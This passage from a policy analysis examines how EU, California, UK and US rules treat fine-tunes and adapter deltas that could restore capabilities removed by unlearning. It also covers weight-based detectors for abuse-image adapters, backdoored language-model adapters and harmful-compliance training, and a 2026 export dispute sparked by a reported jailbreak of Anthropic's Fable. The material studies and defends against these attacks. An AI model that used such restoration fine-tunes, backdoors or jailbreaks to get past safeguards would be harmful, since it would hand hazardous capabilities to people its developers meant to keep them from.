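If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission uses 10²³ as a rough threshold for calling a model general-purpose. Most models in each class exceed their threshold, so the fallback is usually stricter than the limit based on the actual compute. For the 70-billion-weight model it is 63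 times lower, which gives modifiers a reason to look up the original figures.

The Commission made the rule relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would apply unequally to models of different sizes. Its draft had used a fixed limit of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran.

The Commission expects a modification above the limit to change the model noticeably and to use a lot of new data, which regulators and other companies may need to know about. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission also believes the model's provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change that risk.

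These are sensible reasons to regulate large modifications, but they don't show that small ones are safe. The amount of data needed to restore a hazardous capability has no obvious connection to the amount used to train the original model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

### Duties of the modifier and the original provider

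Anyone who modifies an ordinary general-purpose model beyond the threshold must document the modification, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the new training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Those who release the modified model under a free and open-source licence need only the copyright policy and the data summary. None of these duties requires testing whether the modified model could help make a weapon, so lowering the threshold would mostly add paperwork.

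The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model does too. The new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A modifier who stays below the limit normally has no provider duties. The original provider still has its duties, and the Commission's argument about foreseeability seems to imply that these include considering modifications below the limit. A company that releases a model with systemic risk after unlearning should therefore consider whether a small fine-tune would undo the unlearning.

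The Commission treats everything the original provider does to a model after its main training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, so an unlearned release, the complete original and a hazard module kept for approved users would probably all count as one model. Unlearning would not exempt the provider from the systemic-risk rules, because the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model. The AI Office, which supervises these rules, also treats serious security breaches, including theft of a model's parameters, as reportable incidents. Theft of a restoration delta or hazard module could qualify, so EU law gives these files some protection while a large developer holds them.

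### Enforcement in 2026

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

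The one-third rule appears unchanged as of early December 2026. The AI Act amendments that became applicable in July mainly postponed rules for high-risk systems and banned some uses of AI to make sexual images (summarised in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News*, 2026). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for the year, but no result seems to be public.

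### SB 1047 and responsibility for derivatives

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would instead have made the original developer responsible for many of the changes that other people made to its model.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* applied to a "covered model", one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also defined a "covered model derivative", which included an exact copy of a covered model, a copy altered without fine-tuning, and a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. According to the National Law Review, a copy fine-tuned with more operations than that became a covered model itself if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. Whoever fine-tuned it then took on a developer's duties. From 2027, a state board could have changed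 the compute thresholds.

The bill's limit for fine-tuning was 30% of its limit for a new covered model, close to the EU's one-third and the 25% in the US export rule. The bill treated models below the limit differently from the other two rules. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), it barred developers from making a covered model or a derivative available for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable a critical harm.

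Suppose a company had published a covered model after removing its knowledge of virology, and someone had restored that knowledge with a small fine-tune. The bill would have treated the fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the company's model and placed no developer's duties on the person who made it. The company would have had good reason to test for this before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But it could not have supervised everyone who downloaded the weights, so the rule would have burdened open-weight developers most.

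An early version of the bill dealt with restored capabilities more directly. It defined a "hazardous capability" as the ability to enable certain severe harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that this definition covered abilities that would appear only after fine-tuning. The effect would have been similar to that of the secure-activation condition in the encryption rules.

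### How SB 53 counts fine-tuning

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose report led to SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the new bill as much narrower, with a light-touch approach based on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

SB 53 applies to general-purpose "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be covered after another 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on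 AI used the same number without specifying whether fine-tuning counted.

A cumulative count closes that gap, but a small fine-tune barely changes the total. Adding the fine-tune from the worked example to a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would raise the total to about 2.00000004 × 10²⁶. The model is above the limit before and after, whether the fine-tune restored virology knowledge or taught it a bank's writing style. Whoever did the fine-tuning probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because they did almost none of the training.

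The California Legislature recognised part of the problem in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), where it accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

### The worked fine-tune against each limit

In the worked example, fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight model took 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The table shows how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) this is below each limit.

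| Limit | Operations | Limit divided by fine-tune | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fallback, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 7,900 | 3.9 |
| EU, a third of this model's original compute | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 500,000 | 5.7 |
| EU fallback, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 790,000 | 5.9 |
| SB 1047, fine-tune becomes a covered model | 3 × 10²⁵ | 7.1 million | 6.9 |
| SB 53, total for a frontier model | 10²⁶ | 24 million | 7.4 |

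The SB 53 row is there only to compare amounts of compute, because that law also counts the compute used to train the base model. Even the EU's abandoned draft threshold was about 700 times the compute used for the fine-tune.

Nobody has shown that this fine-tune would restore a hazardous capability, but researchers have run attacks of similar size. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models used about 1/600 of the EU limit for models of that size. The filtered models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, so by the Commission's rough test they would not count as general-purpose models.

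Jin and colleagues undid much of the removal in Qwen3.5 with ordinary fine-tuning that took at most 5.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, counting all 35 billion weights for each of 250 million tokens. That is about 1/600 of the lower EU fallback threshold.

The Commission's method for estimating a model's total compute includes the compute used to train any weights that a developer combines, so someone who applies a downloaded delta might have to count the compute used to train the delta. That would add only the small amounts already given.

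Lowering the thresholds would not solve this. Fine-tuning Stanford's Alpaca took 24 hours of processor time, and the attack by O'Brien and colleagues took 34. A threshold low enough to catch the attack would also catch a very large number of harmless fine-tunes.

### The case for counting compute

Compute is useful to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Large runs need planning, so a company usually knows in advance whether it will cross a threshold, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. A small company can check whether it is over the threshold with one multiplication, without needing a biologist, access to sensitive test questions or a discussion with a regulator about what its model can do.

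Compute also works reasonably well for finding the most capable new models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) observes that compute is the most concrete of the AI Act's several ways to identify systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that is comparable to the most advanced ones, but a mediocre model with one restored hazardous capability would fit that test poorly.

High thresholds also protect small developers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most people who fine-tune models will have no provider duties, so they can build on existing models without excessive regulation. Nearly all fine-tunes are harmless, and many of their developers are individuals or small firms that could not afford legal advice.

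The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability and is looking for other criteria that small developers could use easily. It already allows exceptions to the 10²³ figure in both directions, so a model below it can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. It gives no explicit exception for those who modify models, but its test for them is whether capabilities or systemic risk change significantly, and compute is only an indication of that. The Commission could therefore argue that a small fine-tune restoring a dangerous capability makes someone a provider, though that person could reasonably reply that the Commission's FAQ mentions only the one-third limit.

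### Testing capability or purpose

A capability test would measure what the modified model can do, so it could detect a restored hazardous capability however little compute the modification took. It also would not flag a fine-tune that used a lot of compute to improve a model's Finnish.

A simple test such as WMDP takes little compute. If each of its 3,668 questions uses 200 tokens, a model with 70 billion weights needs about 10¹⁷ operations to answer them all, or 2.4% of the compute in the worked fine-tune. But a high score would not establish that the model was dangerous. More realistic tests, like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, require specialists and time, and few people who make adapters could repeat them.

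Mass testing would also be inefficient if hazards are rare. If 10 of 100,000 fine-tunes restored a dangerous capability, a test that caught all 10 but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms to investigate. The Commission notes that the field of outside evaluators is still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent.

A legislature could instead consider why someone modified the model, as some criminal laws on image generators do. This would distinguish O'Brien and colleagues, who were testing a safeguard, from an attacker who used the same documents. It would also exempt the bank's adapter without testing. But intent is hard to prove from a file of weights, and a person can restore a capability by accident, as happened with ordinary instruction data in Qwen3.5.

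Testing the base model is more practical because one set of tests can cover many possible fine-tunes. Williams and colleagues also describe rules that would require original developers to monitor modifications, block those that weaken safeguards, or vet customers before letting them fine-tune. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers could do all of this and run its strictest tests only when a customer's data or results looked suspicious. An open-weight developer loses that control once it releases the weights and has to rely on its earlier tests.

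## Image-model adapters in criminal law and on hosting sites

Compute thresholds apply regardless of a modification's purpose, but British criminal law makes purpose the test for one kind of file. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool built to generate child sexual abuse images, regardless of its size or the compute used to make it. Such a tool can be a LoRA adapter for an image model. Parliament restricted these files, even though anyone can download their base models, because the files have almost no lawful use.

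### The UK offence

UK law already banned making, possessing or sharing abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but not the models people had tuned to produce them. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) explains that offenders sell these models to each other. It cites an anonymous web page, found by the Internet Watch Foundation, that had links to models of 128 named victims.

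The Act adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. It is an offence to make or adapt "a thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also an offence. The images include photographs, realistic fakes and some non-photographic pictures, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act creates parallel offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland, though the Scottish version leaves out the non-photographic pictures.

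The definition very probably covers an adapter with no base model attached, although it doesn't mention AI, weights or adapters. "Thing" includes information in electronic form, which describes a file of weights. An adapter can't create images alone, but it facilitates their creation once someone adds it to a base model. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025), written for an earlier version of the text, give models trained on existing abuse material as an example of what the definition covers. The definition should also cover a full weight delta for the same reason, so it avoids the doubt in the US export rule about whether differences between weights count as weights.

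The general-purpose base model is outside the offence if its developer did not make it for this use. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but the Act does not specifically exempt them. Their protection therefore depends on the words "for use".

Someone charged with possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect, so prosecutors do not have to prove knowledge. People who make or adapt a generator cannot use this defence, presumably because they know what it is for. Someone who received a generator without asking for it also has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

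Further defences protect the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom when it does its online safety work, and people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime. There is no general defence for research, but the factsheet describes a separate power for a minister to permit chosen organisations to possess generators, for example to test what they can do. An academic who wanted to study a real generator would therefore need permission, or have to persuade a court that the work was meant to prevent crime.

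The same Act contains a second offence, for "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of people. Its wording differs from that of the first offence in ways that matter for files with lawful uses.

| | Child sexual abuse images | Fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Acts covered | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying, offering | Making, adapting, supplying, offering |
| Test of purpose | Made or adapted "for use" for creating the images | Whether a reasonable person would consider it made or supplied for that use, given all the circumstances |
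| Main defence | Defendant did not know or have cause to suspect (possession and supply only) | Defendant took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| Status | Not in force on 25 August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

The government sets the start date of the abuse-image offence by regulations. On 15 October 2026, the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, its police guidance on the second offence.

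### What a host is liable for

A website that stores users' files could easily possess or supply an illegal adapter without knowing. Under both offences, an internet service provider is not liable for a file a user uploaded if it did not know what the file was at the time and promptly removed it or blocked access to it once it found out. Companies that only carry data across a network, or keep temporary copies to speed up delivery, have similar protection.

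This exemption doesn't require hosts to look for illegal adapters. A host that never screens its files may keep its protection for longer, because screening may give a host knowledge that obliges it to act. It is unclear whether a high score from an automated detector would count as knowledge. A cautious host would probably block access to a flagged file while someone checked it.

The exemption for stored files may not protect a site that also runs adapters on its own servers to generate images for users, because a "thing" can be a service and generating an image goes well beyond storing a file. If a company commits either offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty too. The Act also sets a maximum sentence of ten years for people who run, maintain or moderate an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse, though that offence was not in force in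 late August either.

British companies can commit these offences abroad, but a foreign host with no British owners or staff is much harder to prosecute. The policies of the companies such a host depends on may matter more than the Act.

### Deepfake adapters and Civitai's ban

Adapters that depict real adults are small files that can spread widely when a popular site hosts them. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute analysed the metadata of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They counted almost 35,000 variants made to depict identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded these variants nearly 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. About 96% of the variants targeted women, and the subjects ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than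 10,000 followers.

Hawkins and colleagues found that training an adapter to depict a person could take as few as 20 pictures of them and 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Even on a much faster H100, 15 minutes of training would use less than 1/70,000 of the compute set as the lowest EU limit for modified models.

A count based on metadata misses adapters that uploaders describe vaguely or falsely, and many files contain little metadata. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of 63,288 image adapters from a large hosting platform. About 21% contained a detailed record of how the uploader had trained the adapter. Another 45%, made with a different program, recorded little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. Uploaders can also edit any of this information.

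Civitai had allowed adapters of real people as long as nobody used them for sexual images, but in May 2025 it banned them. The technology site 404 Media reported that Civitai's card processor was cutting it off over sexual content, and that the company linked the ban to the demands of possible replacement processors as well as to new laws. Payment companies had therefore changed the main host's policy before the UK had passed either of its offences. They could do this without showing that any particular adapter was illegal, because Civitai needed their services.

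The files stayed in circulation after the ban. In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. As with LLaMA, anyone who had already downloaded a file could post it again. The ban probably made the adapters harder for casual users to find, since Civitai had combined a search engine, example images and a large audience. But nobody has established how much the ban reduced their use.

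A host can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. An altered copy has a different hash, and so does a newly trained adapter for the same person. To recognise either of these, the host has to examine what the adapter does.

### Identifying an adapter's subject from its weights

Examining an adapter by generating images with it could itself be a crime if the adapter is suspected of producing abuse material. Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute developed a test that uses only the numbers in the adapter's file.

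The removal delta in the first worked example is the column (0, 1) multiplied by the row (−1, −2). The row determines which inputs trigger the change, and the column determines which outputs it affects. In an image model, the column is the better clue to the adapter's subject because it shows what the adapter adds to the image when triggered. Multiplying the delta by ten strengthens the effect but does not change the column's direction.

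A real adapter contains several such pairs in each layer. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, separates them and ranks them by strength. Africa and colleagues take the column of the strongest pair, which they call u₁, from each of the layers that connect the text prompt to the image. They join these columns into one list of 12,480 numbers per adapter and train a simple classifier on lists from adapters whose subjects they know. They can then screen a new adapter without prompts, images or a specialised processor.

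The researchers could not legally train the classifier on abuse-image adapters, so they used harmless substitutes. They trained 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image model, each on a single subject. For 300 adapters the subject was artificial faces of children, youths or adults, and the rest covered subjects such as birds, landscapes and textures. The researchers varied the training settings at random so the classifier could not rely on them.

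The researchers report accuracy as AUROC, or AUC. In a two-way test, this is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen target higher than a randomly chosen non-target. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier's AUC was 0.993 for telling the three age groups apart and 0.976 for telling the seven kinds of subject apart. It fell to 0.50 when the researchers shuffled the labels, and was also close to guessing when they tried to predict the training settings instead of the subject. The classifier was therefore detecting what the adapters had learned. It did about as well as an older method that has to run the model on random noise and record its activations.

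These results are strong for identifying a subject, but they are only indirect evidence about illegal adapters. An adapter trained on children's faces may be lawful, such as one a parent makes to illustrate a family story. The researchers also made all the test adapters themselves, and offenders' files may be more varied. In the tests, the subject remained partly detectable even when an adapter showed it only in response to a hidden trigger.

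The number of lawful files a host flags depends on the score at which it raises an alarm, so it can't be predicted from a high AUROC alone. If the host set the alarm to flag 1% of lawful adapters, a collection of 63,288 would produce about 630 false alarms. Reviewers could not check the flagged adapters by generating images, so they would need other evidence, such as the uploader's history, or help from an authorised body. Adapters that pass such a screen individually may also be harmful in combination.

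### Detectors depend on the base model

Africa and colleagues trained a separate detector for each base model, because the models differ in the number and width of their layers. They report similar results for two newer models, SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell. In their survey of the hosting platform, the FLUX, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 families accounted for 91% of the adapters whose base model was known. A host might therefore cover most image adapters with a few detectors, if a detector built for one model also works on its close variants.

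Language-model adapters are harder to screen. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested a weight-based detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain phrase. The detector measured how unevenly an adapter's changes were spread across parts of the model. On a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, it separated 34 clean and backdoored adapters perfectly. On a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, its AUC fell to 0.65, because the random starting point of training affected the measurement more than the backdoor did.

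Adapter size also mattered. An alarm threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. This problem is easier to fix, since a settings file normally lists the rank and a host can use a different threshold for each rank.

Lelle's other detector runs the adapter on a set of test prompts, and it worked on the larger model without adjustment. On the smaller model, it caught 83–87% of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms, even when the prompts did not resemble the trigger. Hosts can usually run a language model legally, so they can use both kinds of test on text adapters.

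The training method can also mislead a detector. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Some were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favour one over the other. Paul reversed the pairs so that the model learned to favour the worse answer. A classifier separated the healthy adapters from the altered ones perfectly, but the test set had only 11 adapters.

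Paul then took a classifier trained on the DPO adapters and tested it on adapters made by a different method, which writes a chosen direction straight into the weights. Its AUC was 0.00, meaning that it rated all of these adapters as healthier than every DPO adapter. All the adapters made this way had lost the ability to write coherent text, which makes the failure less alarming. It still shows that a detector can make high-confidence errors on files unlike those it was trained on.

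Paul also compared the adapters' weights with their behaviour. Healthy adapters complied with 11.2% of harmful requests, compared with 26.6% for those trained to favour harmful answers and only 15.3% for those trained to favour unhelpful answers. Yet the classifier flagged the unhelpful adapters as reliably as the harmful ones. The classifier had detected a change in training, which is weaker evidence of danger than a test of the model's behaviour.

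### Biological and cyber adapters

Child sexual abuse images are illegal in themselves, so a court can judge an adapter's purpose almost entirely from what it was made to produce. A virology or hacking adapter also has lawful users, so prosecutors would have to establish its purpose from messages, payments or how it was advertised.

Applying a possession offence on the British model to hazardous adapters would risk criminalising legitimate research. Defendants must prove that they had no cause to suspect what the file was, which a biologist who studies these adapters could not do. O'Brien and colleagues would have needed a specific defence for the fine-tunes they made to test their filtered models. A minister could authorise such work in advance, as the UK plans for abuse-image generators, but far more laboratories would need permission.

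The offence on fake intimate images is a better starting point, because the same tool can make images with or without the subject's consent. The offence does not cover possession, and suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse. A company that sold a hacking adapter only to verified security firms could rely on a similar defence. Someone who posted the adapter on a public site would find it harder to do so, because they could not control who downloaded it.

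Screening adapters by their weights should partly carry over to virology. Researchers could legally train detectors on ordinary virology adapters, so they would have less need for substitutes. But a detector that recognises virology would flag an adapter for tutoring medical students as well as one that helps someone make a pathogen more dangerous. It would also need recalibrating for each base model.

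u₁ alone cannot distinguish a removal delta from a restoration delta, because the calculation that produces it treats a column and its negative as the same direction. In the worked example, reversing the delta's sign changes its row to (1, 2) and can leave its column as (0, 1). A detector would have to examine the row and column together and know which version of the model the file was for.

The developer of an unlearned model is better placed than the host to build such a detector, because it has the original weights and knows exactly what it removed. It could check uploads for the host without sharing the secret delta. In the small networks that Kodama and colleagues studied, relearning moved the weights back along the line of the removal, so restoration deltas trained independently by others might resemble the developer's own. If that holds in large models, the host could run the expensive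 capability tests only on the few adapters that match.

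## The 2026 US dispute over licensing model weights

In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign person Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its most advanced models at the time. The order restricted two whole models, whereas Britain restricted one kind of adapter by passing a criminal law that describes it. The order lasted 18 days, and no court decided what it controlled. This matters for weight deltas because a licence for a model's weights would cover different files and services from a licence for access to the model or for its dangerous abilities. In the following months, a second argument grew over whether the government should also restrict open-weight models.

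### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from wide release because of the model's hacking ability. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with cybersecurity safeguards, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Three days later Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required an individual licence for any export or transfer of either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement included deemed exports, so it also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

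Lutnick gave two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told reporters that the department had never used this power before. The other was a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. This notice, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Lutnick did not rely on 4E091, the unenforced entry for model weights.

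The second ground fits the order poorly because the regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person, so even a hospital in Britain needed a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Reports differ on what prompted the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a dispute over a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak of Fable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies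 after block* instead attributes the order to concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic got the same results from less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a company suing over the order, so it had an interest in the outcome. But if the test was sound, blocking Fable did little to keep this ability from attackers.

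### Shutdown, restoration and a dropped lawsuit

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check each user's nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick to justify the order. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability.

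On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement on Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. At the government's request, OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at first.

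Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement, but did not define when he would do so or give Anthropic a right to appeal.

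Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had sued the government on 23 June. In its complaint, summarised in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore never decided whether using a model counts as exporting it, and the government could try the same approach with another company.

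### Weights, model, access or capability

Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export law, because they are the technology itself and anyone with enough computing power can run them. But Anthropic's customers never received Fable's weights, so a control on weights alone would have mainly affected the company's foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

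The order also restricted access. Fable customers send prompts over the internet and get answers without seeing the weights or the code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked this power. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

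Distillation may be the government's best argument for controlling access, since a foreign laboratory could train its own model on Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak. The export regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled person can recover the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

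The controlled item might also be a capability. Rozenshtein suggests a model's answer could be technology if it contained information necessary to develop controlled hacking tools. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, not any type of answer. Mayer Brown thinks the government may have been concerned only with the models' offensive abilities. It suggests the bureau could define these abilities technically and publish a control that applies to every developer.

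### Sending someone a delta

Suppose an American developer has a hazard module for a closed model and wants a foreign vaccine laboratory to use it. The developer could send the module to the laboratory, if it already has the rest of the model, or keep the whole model on its own servers and let the laboratory log in.

| What the government controls | Sending the file | Giving access on the developer's servers |
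|---|---|---|
| Weights | Probably needs a licence | No licence |
| Named model | Unclear, because the module alone is not the model | Depends on whether use counts as an export |
| Access | Not covered by a rule about access alone | Needs a licence |
| Dangerous capability | Needs a licence if the module supplies the capability | Needs a licence if the answers supply it |

Controlling weights would encourage developers to keep such files on their own servers, which is safer, but controlling access would remove much of their reason to do so. The 26 June exemption could reduce this problem. It resembles the vetted access that developers could offer for hazard modules, except that the government chose the users and published no criteria for joining the list.

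A control based on capability fits deltas best because it could cover a file that restores virology knowledge without covering harmless adapters. Officials would have to define the capability, test for it, and compare the result with what other models can already do. The evidence about GPT-5.5 shows why that comparison matters.

An "is informed" letter could also be useful for deltas because it is fast. If the bureau learned that a company was about to send a hazard module to a suspicious buyer, it could require a licence the same day. But the bureau would have to know who held the file, and its power to require a licence would normally end once the file became public.

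A rule about deltas would not have helped with Fable, because the dispute did not involve anyone changing the weights. The tester got past Fable's safeguards with a jailbreak, and Anthropic responded with a better classifier.

### Marginal risk

The US government had already considered whether to restrict open-weight models. In 2024, the NTIA (National Telecommunications and Information Administration), an agency in the Commerce Department, advised it to monitor the risks and not to restrict the weights for the time being. The agency based its analysis on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what already exists. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

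- The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when the developer keeps them.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from less powerful models, such as those with fewer than 10 billion weights.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models that people can already download.

The NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. It also warned that the existence of one unsafe open model doesn't make it wise to release another.

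The risk a delta adds should be measured against the models that people can already download. By this measure, the delta that restores the hazardous capabilities unlearned from Zephyr adds no risk, but a virology module from a powerful secret model could add a great deal. The baseline should also include deltas that people could easily make themselves, even if nobody has published them.

The 10-billion-weight figure works less well because it would leave out the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* and the version of Evo 2 that researchers fine-tuned on viruses. A specialised model can be small and still be the best available at a dangerous task. An adapter is much smaller still, so any size limit would have to count the base and the delta together.

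The NTIA acknowledged that evidence that would justify a restriction may arrive too late, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. This is less of a problem for deltas, because a developer that has an unreleased delta and its base model can measure what the delta adds before deciding whether to publish it.

### Proposals to restrict open weights

By the summer of 2026, many of the best open-weight models were Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate from July that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some US officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged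 distillation of American ones. Lawfare reported in September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table".

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open weights. The signatories argue in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* that open weights increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. They also accept that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. The Tech Policy Press article also opposes a ban, but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

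Hedlin argues for American open models on safety grounds. If the United States stopped releasing them, he argues, users elsewhere would turn to Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to adapt. He wants American researchers to develop better ways of removing dangerous capabilities and to share the methods with China. Under his proposal, the federal government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, payable only when they delivered open models that met set standards of performance and safety. Agencies that benefit from running their own models would favor American open ones, and closed-model companies would sell other American developers the right to train on their outputs.

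This plan would create more of the files that a delta rule would cover, because developers that remove a capability before release usually keep the original model. The safety standards should therefore address how well the removal survives fine-tuning and how the developer stores the original. A company could ease the storage problem by selling only the outputs of an unlearned model. The buyer could train a student model on them, much as Lee and colleagues did, and would have no secret delta to guard.

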